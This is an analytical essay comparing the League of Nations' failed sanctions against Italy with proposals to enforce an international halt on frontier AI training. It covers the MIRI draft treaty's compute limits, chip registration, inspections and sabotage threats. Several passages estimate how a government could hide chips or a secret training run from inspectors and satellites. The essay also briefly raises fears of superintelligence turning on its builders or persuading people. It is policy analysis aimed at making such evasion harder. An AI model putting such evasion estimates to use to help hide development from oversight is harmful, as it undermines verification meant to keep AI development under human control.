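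In July 1938 ministers from Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries except Iceland met in Copenhagen. *Le Nord* (1938) reports that sanctions and relations with the League were their main subject. Their communiqué declared that sanctions had become optional for every member. Legally this was not very different from the resolutions of 1921, but politically it was a large change. Most of these governments had freely chosen to join the sanctions in 1935, and now they were announcing in advance that they might not join future ones.

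Chamberlain had been partly right in October 1935. Small states did start to rearm, but the seven that met at Copenhagen tried to avoid becoming anyone's enemy rather than seek an alliance with their strongest neighbour. In the spring of 1940, Germany invaded five of them.

### Italy and Germany

Lifting sanctions did not bring Italy back to the League. When the Assembly met in September 1936, it allowed Ethiopia's delegates to take their seats, and Italy stayed away. On 23 October the Italian and German foreign ministers, Galeazzo Ciano and Konstantin von Neurath, signed a secret protocol in Berlin. They agreed to consult each other about the League, to co-operate over the Spanish Civil War and to oppose a renewal of the Locarno treaties. Germany recognised the conquest of Ethiopia and received trading rights there, while Italy promised diplomatic support for Germany's colonial claims. Ciano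 also gave Hitler stolen British government papers to turn him against Britain.

Mussolini first described Italy's relationship with Germany as an "axis" in a speech in Milan on 1 November 1936. On 11 December 1937 he announced that Italy was leaving the League, seventeen months after members had lifted sanctions partly to keep it in.

Keeping sanctions would not necessarily have been better for relations with Italy. Mussolini had already given way over Austria in January 1936, and Germany and Austria signed an agreement on 11 July, four days before sanctions ended. Italy's rapprochement with Germany therefore began while sanctions were in force, and it continued after they were lifted. Resentment probably contributed, but the war in Spain, which broke out within days of the lifting, gave Mussolini and Hitler a reason to cooperate.

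### Does backing down damage later threats?

Greenwood was asking about what political scientists call a reputation for resolve, the belief that a state will carry out its threats because it has done so before. Political scientists disagree about how much such reputations matter.

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) examines how governments privately explained one another's behaviour in three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia. They usually attributed an opponent's retreat to its circumstances rather than its character, so they did not assume it would retreat again.

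Daryl Press reached a similar result in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), which covers the crises before the Second World War and the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. He asked whether leaders judged a threat by the other side's record or by its present strength and interests. If the record mattered, the Germans should have often mentioned Britain and France's earlier retreats when they discussed the two countries in 1938 and 1939. Press found that they mostly discussed the military balance.

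Others have found that a state's record does matter. Paul Huth's *Extended Deterrence and the Prevention of War* (1988) compared 58 cases in which one state tried to protect another from attack. Deterrence was more likely to fail if the defender had backed down in its last confrontation with the same attacker. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), argued that Mercer and Press were wrong to look for the effects of reputation within crises, because both sides have already taken it into account by then. A weak reputation should instead make challenges more likely to begin. Across a large number of international disputes, they found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

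I find this last objection persuasive, because challenges that a good reputation prevented don't appear in a study of crises. But statistics of this kind cannot easily separate a reputation for weakness from actual weakness, since a weak state is also more likely both to back down and to be challenged. Huth's finding is also hard to apply to 1936, because Britain and France had backed down against Italy, and the question is what Germany learned from that.

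### What Hitler said

Three records of Hitler's own words are relevant here. In February 1936, three weeks before he sent troops into the Rhineland, he discussed the plan with Ulrich von Hassell, the German ambassador in Rome. According to Hassell's note, Hitler thought Britain was militarily weak and busy elsewhere, and he did not expect a military response. He thought economic sanctions were possible but had become very unpopular with the smaller countries that had to apply them. This is the clearest sign that he had drawn a lesson from the Ethiopian war, but he drew it while sanctions were still in force, so he cannot have learned it from their removal in July.

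In November 1937 Hitler explained his plans for war to his military chiefs and foreign minister at a meeting that his adjutant, Friedrich Hossbach, wrote up. He mentioned briefly that the Ethiopian war had damaged Britain's prestige, as part of a longer argument that Britain had too many commitments around the world to fight over central Europe. That argument is mainly a judgement about strength and interests, as Press would expect.

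The best-known remark dates from August 1939, when Hitler told his generals that their enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. He was plainly judging Britain and France by their past behaviour, but the behaviour he cited was at Munich, where they had given way to him personally. In the same speech he also argued that they were in no position to help Poland. He was wrong about what they would do, since both declared war twelve days later.

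The sanctions had meanwhile led German planners to prepare for a blockade, which suggests they did not think such threats were empty. The Ethiopian war probably did make Hitler more confident that the League would not stop him, but it influenced him less than the Rhineland and Munich, where he tested Britain and France himself.

### Did the League have any credibility to lose?

In the *Foreign Policy* article *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (2025) argues that collective security in the full sense cannot have died because "it was never alive". By the full sense he means a union of all the major powers against any aggressor, which the League was supposed to be. This assumes that everyone will agree on who the aggressor is, and that all the major powers will accept the cost and danger of stopping it even when their own interests are not at stake.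 Walt expects some of them to stand aside and leave the work to others.

The Ethiopian case supports only part of this. Nearly all League members agreed within days that Italy was the aggressor, and about fifty governments gave up some trade for a country in which few of them had any interest. Monteiro told the Assembly that it had been an exceptionally easy case for collective action. The effort failed because governments were no longer willing to run risks, as Walt would predict. If they could not go further in a case that easy, the League's guarantee had probably never offered much protection against a great power, and the events of 1936 mainly made this public.

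Walt thinks that less ambitious arrangements have sometimes helped. These include alliances against a common threat and agreements between rivals to limit their competition in specific ways, such as the American and Soviet treaties on nuclear weapons. They require less of their members, because each government joins to protect itself from a danger it already recognises. He thinks even these are not very effective and are becoming less so.

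## How an agreement to halt frontier AI would be enforced

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a government or company may build. The United States and China have begun to talk about the dangers, two leading AI companies have voluntarily slowed parts of their work, and the US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The most detailed plan for going further is a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025. The draft is far more precise than the League Covenant, but it would probably be least effective against the United States and China, the two great powers that are supposed to lead it.

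### What exists in December 2026

By late September the United States and China had held a first dialogue on AI, as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Afterwards the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

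The two governments also agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to also exchange methods for testing advanced systems before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what US-China relations allow.

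Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent reported that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On the same trip, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

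American export controls are binding, but they are meant to keep the United States ahead of China. The best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules, partly to stop Chinese organisations from renting computing power in data centres abroad.

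Companies have gone a little further than governments. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI complained in it that the company had paused work on its best models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were following similar standards.

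US Senator Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce a bill in January that would ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced work until new safety rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). If it passed, it would bind companies in the United States but not their competitors in China.

### The limits on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the MIRI draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define artificial superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They think nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and want to postpone building one until somebody does, which could take decades. They admit that the political will for this does not exist.

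The central rule limits how much computation developers may use to train an AI system. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
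| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that existed before the agreement | Prohibited |

The upper limit is lower than the amount of training compute some developers had already used. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit. The agreement would leave these models in use but stop anyone from improving them much.

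Scher and colleagues' draft agreement limits the computation used to train an AI system. They would rather limit what the system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. A numerical limit also prevents arguments about what counts as a breach. League members could claim that Japan's undeclared fighting in Manchuria was not a war, but 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is plainly over a limit of 10²⁴. The draft also treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's intentions. The accused can still dispute the facts, as David Hunter Miller pointed out about a similar rule in the Geneva Protocol.

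The limit on computation also becomes less useful over time. Better training methods have been reducing the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year, and a single discovery can reduce it by more. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, was worth about two years of progress. The draft therefore prohibits some research too. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is the least attractive part of the plan, as they more or less concede, but without it a government could get round the limit by developing better training methods.

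### Finding the chips

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier AI system. The MIRI draft would give each member 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and put them in declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to declare their chips.

After that, members would update their lists at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction, so a government could not take a few thousand off its list just by reporting that they had burned in a fire.

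Inspectors and cameras would monitor the declared facilities. Inspectors could measure power use and rerun some of the work to check the operator's account of it. They could also require the chips to be connected by slow cables, which would hinder training more than running a finished system, because training requires chips to exchange much more data. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

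The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited amount of training. Larger clusters would take much less time if each chip stayed as efficient, though in practice clusters lose some efficiency as they grow.

| H100s, or their equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard they are to find |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |
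| 100 | 4 months | Probably difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

The middle of the table is the most worrying because a thousand chips might escape notice and could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two weeks. But that limit is cautious. Many existing models exceed it, and nobody knows how much more computation a dangerous system would need. If it needed a hundred times the limit, a thousand hidden chips would have to run for more than three years.

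The draft also allows inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to sign without this exception. But a military data centre would be a natural place to hide a secret project. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that unequal rules could damage the agreement if members thought them unfair. Other governments might claim the exception too, as they did with the assurance given to Germany at Locarno.

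### Who decides that someone has cheated?

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the MIRI agreement. It would make all its decisions by consensus, including whether to approve "challenge inspections", or searches of suspicious sites. Under this rule, either government could block an inspection of its own territory, much as Japan blocked the League Council's resolution on Manchuria in October 1931.

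A technical body would run the system day to day. Its director could lower the training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from the same institute on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, would create a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, and a simple majority could order a challenge inspection. This is closer to Article 15 of the Covenant, under which the League could report against Japan without Japan's agreement. But the majority could not force a great power to admit inspectors, and a great power may be less willing to join a body that can outvote it.

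The veto in the newer draft probably matters less than it appears to. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to monitor each other with their own satellites and spies and reach their own conclusions. In 1921 League members also gave themselves the right to judge each breach, and they used it as an excuse to do nothing. Two rivals who suspect each other of building a decisive weapon are more likely to see a breach where there is none than to ignore a real one.

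The inspectors could help with this without any vote being needed. A government that wanted to use a monitored data centre for prohibited training would have to deceive the other side's inspectors or expel them, and it would be hard to give an innocent reason for expelling them. The inspectors would work a little like Dan Altman's tripwire, but they would be unarmed civilians rather than troops.

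### What follows a breach

The MIRI draft's general promise to act against outsiders is weaker than its rules on chips. Members must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to stop states outside the agreement from building superintelligence. A government could therefore keep its promise without helping, as long as it did not impede those measures. On paper, Article 16 was stronger because it required every member to end its trade with the attacker.

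Some of the pressure on states outside the agreement would be automatic. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make chips, whether or not they had done anything wrong. The League could only begin its embargo after an attack. An embargo already in force needs no emergency meeting and gives outsiders less chance to stockpile. It also gives governments a reason to join, since members would be allowed to own and use large numbers of chips.

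This works less well if the country that cheats is a member. Chip sales between members would normally be allowed, so a government could build up its supply legally and then leave the agreement. To address this, Scher and colleagues would require the Executive Council to approve each transfer of chip-making equipment and let it limit the number of chips members produce each year. But the United States and China could each veto a limit that affected them.

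If a state started building superintelligence, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. The chips would be gathered in known places partly so that members could disable them more easily if they had to. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, meant to make such "Protective Actions" less common.

The League never escalated in this way against Italy. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good verification and "political will for enforcement" would be enough to stop rogue states. They are probably right about a small state that the United States and China both wanted to stop. The League's threats did work on Yugoslavia and Greece. But these cases are little guide to what would happen if one of the two governments in charge broke the agreement.

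### Chip production and the chips already delivered

The supply of advanced AI chips is much more concentrated than the supply of oil was in 1935. Scher and colleagues described it in late 2025:

| Stage | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia designs the vast majority |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has about 90 per cent of the market |
| Factories able to make most AI chips | Probably two or three plants |
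| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two or three companies dominate |

If League members had stopped selling oil to Italy, it could have bought oil from the United States, which was outside the League. A state that lost access to TSMC's factories and ASML's machines would have no comparable alternative supplier. A chip embargo would also need the co-operation of only a handful of governments, so the League comparison is encouraging on this point.

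China is trying to replace American chips. In November Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they wanted to develop their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". Trump, however, told reporters that China would make the chips itself if the United States stopped selling them. A state that can produce its own chips could run a frontier project without foreign suppliers, although worse chips would make the project slower and more expensive.

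The concentration of most advanced chipmaking in Taiwan also causes a political problem, because China claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. This might solve the legal difficulty, but China, one of the two governments running the embargo, would still claim the island.

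Even a perfect embargo on new chips would leave the old ones working. They would be like Italy's stockpiled oil, except that they would not be used up. A chip can do the same work every day until it fails or becomes obsolete, usually after a few years. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 existing H100s could do more than 3,000 times the prohibited amount of training in a year.

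A state that wanted to train a dangerous system could also stop running chatbots and business software and give the chips to one project, just as Italy could have saved its oil for the army. Its citizens would complain, but it would not have to import anything.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the total number of unmonitored chips, whatever share of the world's supply they make up. Some people object that the old chips hardly matter, because factories will soon have produced far more new ones. But Scher and colleagues seem right, since a cluster large enough to train a dangerous system is still dangerous after someone else builds a bigger one. Because the total matters, they want inspectors to find existing chips as well as count new ones leaving the factory.

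Chips are more vulnerable than oil was in one respect, because they need electricity to work. A large data centre uses so much that intelligence agencies can often find it, and cutting its power stops the chips.

### Threatening sabotage

Another proposal relies on rivals stopping each other, without an agreement or a common authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If governments expected their own projects to be sabotaged, they would have little reason to attempt them.

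The main advantage of this plan is that nobody has to wait for a vote, so the accused has no veto. No small state has to give up trade, and a successful attack would affect chips that the violator already owned. The plan might also work quickly, unlike the sanctions on Italy.

But the threat works only if a state believes it. Britain would not risk closing the Suez Canal even against Italy, which it expected to defeat. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either could treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. A government that doubted its intelligence reports, or hoped for a trade deal next month, would have good reasons to wait, and the violator might understand this and carry on.

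It is also unclear when a state should act. A treaty can set a limit on training, but rivals without a treaty may disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance, so one may attack a project that its owner considers ordinary business.

The MIRI plan partly depends on the same threat. Scher and colleagues think that gathering chips in known places would make a threat to disable them more believable. But under the plan, members would first have agreed on what was forbidden, and inspectors would help them find out whether it was happening.

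### Building it together

A third possibility is for governments to put the most powerful computers under international control and let only a joint organisation develop advanced AI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such an organisation, the Multinational AGI Consortium, in 2023. Its members would ban advanced AI development everywhere else.

Governments could place some of their chips in a pool run by an international body and share the benefits. If this worked, a government that cheated would lose its share, and it would have fewer chips of its own to cheat with. The arrangement is roughly what League members would have had if they had handed their oil to the League before Italy invaded Abyssinia and drawn what they needed from it.

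However, the country hosting the organisation's computers could seize them. Dividing them between several countries would reduce this risk but might leave each great power with enough to start development on its own. A joint project would also still face the problem of enforcement, because the ban on outside work would need the same searches for hidden chips as the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues object more fundamentally that an international body would not know how to make superintelligence safe either, but they think a carefully monitored joint project might be a condition for eventually lifting the halt they propose.

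### The League's questions

Scher and colleagues take their precedents mainly from arms control, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and later agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. They do not make the comparison with the League's sanctions shown in this table.

| Question | League against Italy | MIRI draft | Threatened sabotage | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the duty to act automatic? | In the Covenant, but not after 1921 | Partly: the chip embargo on outsiders is, stronger measures are not | No | Only if members agree on this in advance |
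| Can the accused block a finding? | No | The United States and China can block the Council, but not each other's own conclusions | No | Depends on the voting rules |
| Does it cover the decisive good? | No, oil was left out | Yes, both chips and research | Yes, it targets the project itself | Yes, if members hand over enough chips |
| Can an outside supplier replace it? | Yes, the United States | Only slowly, except where a state makes its own chips | Perhaps, if the state can rebuild | As in the MIRI draft |
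| Do the enforcers need the violator? | Yes, against Germany | Yes, for trade and to run the agreement | Yes, for trade | Yes, as a partner in the project |
| How long from detection to effect? | 46 days to begin trade sanctions, about a year to exhaust Italy's gold | Possibly hours at a monitored site, unknown at a hidden one | Possibly days | Quick inside the project, unknown outside it |

All three proposals cover the decisive good better than the League did. They deal much less well with the problem that enforcers may need the violator for other reasons. The United States and China have been holding their AI talks alongside negotiations on farm purchases and on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods in each direction. An American president who suspected a secret Chinese data centre would have to decide whether confronting China was worth losing those deals, and a Chinese leader who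 suspected an American one would face the same choice. Britain and France faced a similar choice over Italy and tried to avoid making it.

Other governments might find enforcement even harder. If the United States broke the agreement, China would probably want to cut off its supply of new chips. But China would need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, which both depend on the United States for their defence. Nvidia is also an American company, and American data centres already hold enormous numbers of its chips.

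The time available may also be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt on others, the next competitor might take a couple of years. Sanctions as slow as those on Italy would have some effect within two years, but might not within six months.

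Other countries could have much less time to stop a government that already has the chips. At the efficiency in the table of chip clusters, 100,000 H100s could finish a training run a hundred times over the limit in about twelve days. The League took almost four times as long just to begin its trade sanctions on Italy. Inspectors at a monitored site might be able to have the power cut before the run finished, but stopping a run at a hidden site would depend on how soon someone found it. Scher and colleagues admit that destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them would give other countries far more time, perhaps a decade or longer. They decided against it because the world would also lose the benefits of existing AI systems.

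## Where the comparison with the 1930s breaks down

Italy announced its invasion of Ethiopia, but a government that broke a halt on frontier AI would probably try to keep its project secret. Most differences between the two cases, like this one, make a halt harder to enforce than the Covenant was. But two differences could make enforcement easier, since dangerous AI might threaten the enforcers themselves, which the fall of Ethiopia did not, and the most likely enforcers could offer to stop building it too.

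### Could a secret project stay hidden?

Chip smuggling is probably the best evidence so far of how well outsiders can keep track of AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median estimate.

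Inspectors backed by a treaty could do better, since nobody now has the right to search Chinese data centres for smuggled chips. Intelligence agencies may also know more than journalists do. But in 2026 IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that the agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing, which suggests that they cannot yet monitor it well.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think inspectors could control declared sites and track new chips. They are much less confident about finding hidden chips, and expect this part of the system to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Within 28 hours, a site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

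Business records help to fill the gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It matched just 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

The most optimistic estimates come from AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A country that hid the rest would supposedly need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A reader's comment quotes an estimate from the plan's supplement that China, with a year's preparation, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of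 the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

Even 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, that many chips could complete a training run a hundred times over the limit in about four days. The estimate of a decade therefore assumes that a decisive advantage would take far more than one such run.

The AI Futures Project thinks that AI would take about six times as long to improve itself to superintelligence with a tenth of the computing power. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would take 36 times as long, so progress that would otherwise take six months would take 18 years. But the group's range for the first cut is 3.5 to 8 times, and if both cuts slowed progress by only 3.5 times, the same progress would take about six years. Its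 members had different intuitions about secret projects, and the group says it is still very uncertain.

Nuclear inspection has a longer record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the strongest systems have had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors missed some serious violations. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency estimates the chance of detecting a secret weapons programme at about 90 per cent. The paper lists four that came to light after 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Nobody can count the programmes that stayed hidden, and detection did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. The chance of detecting a secret AI programme is probably lower, because ordinary businesses buy AI chips, while very few have a use for enriched uranium.

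Governments would find forbidden research harder to detect than forbidden data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, but ranks them only by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks. The evidence that small projects could escape notice is fairly strong, but estimates of what they could achieve are much weaker.

### Knowledge cannot be handed back

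Haile Selassie returned to his capital in 1941, and China recovered Manchuria in 1945. Nobody could reverse a breach of an AI halt so completely. A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy, and the engineers who made it would still know how they did it. A government could promise to delete the file, but inspectors could hardly prove that no copy remained.

Other countries could also copy the knowledge behind frontier AI, which they could not do with conquered territory such as Ethiopia. In testimony to an American government commission, Lohn (2026) listed trained models, algorithms and practical knowledge of how to train models among the things China might want to steal. RAND warns that stolen algorithmic insights could save a rival years of work.

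This makes prevention more important and later punishment less useful. Enforcement after a breach would still have some use, because a copied model needs chips and electricity to run. Other governments could limit what the model did by disabling the hardware, but they might have to keep doing so for a long time, with less and less effect as training methods improved. At the rate of improvement RAND reports for 2012 to 2023, about 55 chips five years from now could do what takes 10,000 today. A ban on research would presumably slow this down, but nobody knows by how much.

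An agreement that collapses could also leave the world worse off than if it had never been signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *Plan A*, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that governments might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so a new race would be faster than the one they had stopped. If the deal breaks down, his team wants governments to destroy the data centres built after it was made. A halt that also limits chip production, as the MIRI draft would, reduces this problem.

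### Would the danger threaten everyone?

Britain could let Ethiopia fall without endangering itself. Some people argue that no government could be so detached about superintelligence, because it would probably kill everyone, including its builders. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares building it to suicide. Even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders do not want to die. If every government understood the danger, none would have a reason to break a ban, and each would want to help enforce it for its own protection.

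Yudkowsky and Soares concede on their website that some leaders may see better odds, and that a reckless government might accept a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone for a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power. They insist that the real odds are nowhere near that good. They also argue that an unconvinced leader would hesitate to defy the United States, China, Russia and other powers if those powers all believed their survival was at stake.

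Kokotajlo similarly argues that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, but that under current conditions its AI systems would more likely than not turn on it. A president could also use superintelligence to become a dictator, which gives that president's own citizens a reason to want a deal. He compares the co-operation a deal would require to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments planned the war together while Soviet spies were stealing American atomic secrets.

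The alliance that defeated Germany formed only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. The danger from AI is still a prediction, and leaders can doubt it. According to VOA, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" in November 2026, but conceded that it had "some bad elements". Leaders who take the danger seriously can still want to be ahead. Anthropic, which has slowed some of its own work because of the risks, argues that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

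Fear alone might not stop cheating either. Two frightened governments might agree on a low limit, and then each decide that slightly exceeding it was safe enough and worth the advantage. The *Plan A* scenario gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10 per cent chance of winning, and so concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China would gain from signing and cheating even if the project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed the United States.

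League members had signed a statement of shared danger in Article 11, but they did not act as though a war in Ethiopia threatened them. If leaders believed that a foreign AI project would kill them, enforcement would be far easier, and that would probably be the most important difference from the 1930s. There is little evidence so far that American and Chinese leaders believe this. Some people building AI are more worried. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

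### Nuclear weapons

Britain expected to win a war with Italy, but a war between the United States and China could destroy both countries because both have nuclear weapons. The threat of force as a last resort is therefore much less credible against either of them, and any sanction that might lead to fighting is riskier to impose.

On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcing a ban might require military action, even war, and argue that saving the human race would justify it. They cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 is another. But neither Iran nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so these attacks are a poor guide to what would happen if someone bombed a data centre in China or the United States.

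A government might run that risk if it were certain the alternative was extinction. Otherwise it would have better reasons for caution than Britain had over the Suez Canal. Nuclear weapons might help in one respect, since a state that can already deter an invasion could perhaps safely give up an uncertain lead in AI. This is speculative, because its government might fear that a rival's AI would eventually make its nuclear forces useless.

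### The enforcers are developers too

Britain and France had empires, as Japanese spokesmen often pointed out, but they were not trying to conquer Ethiopia. To halt frontier AI, the United States and China would have to stop others from developing it while leading the world in developing it themselves.

The United States would sacrifice a lot by giving up its lead in AI. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Leicht also argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States can change how its own companies behave by passing a law, without a treaty. Inspections would also require both governments to expose details of models they increasingly treat as strategic secrets.

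But two developers can each agree to stop if the other does, without anyone else losing territory. The League could not offer Italy a comparable deal. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China might welcome such an agreement because it is behind, and an enforced tie would be better than losing. The United States would have to accept a tie despite being ahead, which is why Trump's remark matters.

This difference probably makes a halt harder to begin but could make it easier to maintain. Both governments would know what to look for and have strong reasons to watch each other. But if they agreed to raise the limit, or quietly let each other exceed it, no other country could stop them.

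### Private companies

Private companies mattered in 1935 mainly as suppliers, like the American oil companies. In AI they also do much of the building.

Some violations of an AI halt would be easier to stop than the invasions of the 1930s because the violator would be a company. A company has offices, staff, investors and building permits, and its government can search it or close it down without risking a war. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that this would slow China anyway, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances. That may be true, but the extent of their reliance is a matter of opinion, and restrictions might encourage them to become more independent.

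Companies can also resist. The AI Futures Project expects that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, there will be tens of trillions of dollars of economic pressure against regulation and enormous public pressure for it. A government could claim not to have known what one of its companies was doing, and foreigners might find this hard to disprove. The League faced similar uncertainty in 1931, when nobody was sure whether Tokyo controlled the Kwantung Army. A government that wants to obey an agreement can probably control its companies, so private ownership seems a smaller obstacle than the others. The evidence for this is thin, because no government has yet ordered its leading AI companies to stop for good.

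### What would count as a breach?

League members argued about whether undeclared fighting counted as war, even though it is clear whether an army has crossed a border. AI systems become more capable gradually, with no obvious threshold.

The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem by limiting computation instead of capability. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. But a government could still build a dangerous system within the limits by using computation more efficiently, and some systems that exceed the limits would be harmless.

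*Plan A* would let the United States and China jointly raise a cap on AI capability, so they would have to keep agreeing on where to set it. The AI Futures Project also wants a limit on how persuasive AI may be, but has not worked out how to write that rule. Inspectors would need a way to distinguish an AI that helps people learn from one that talks them into agreeing with it.

A government could also exceed a vague limit a little at a time, and rivals might hesitate to risk a crisis over each small step. A numerical limit would make enforcement easier, but somebody would have to keep updating it.

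### Will governments ever agree?

Leicht thinks nearly all of this planning is premature. He argues that governments sign serious agreements in brief periods when their interests happen to align, and that a well-designed proposal cannot create such a period. The costly naval arms race after the First World War went on for years, and ended with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 only once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did not last, even though it concerned one country and a weapon whose dangers everyone already understood.

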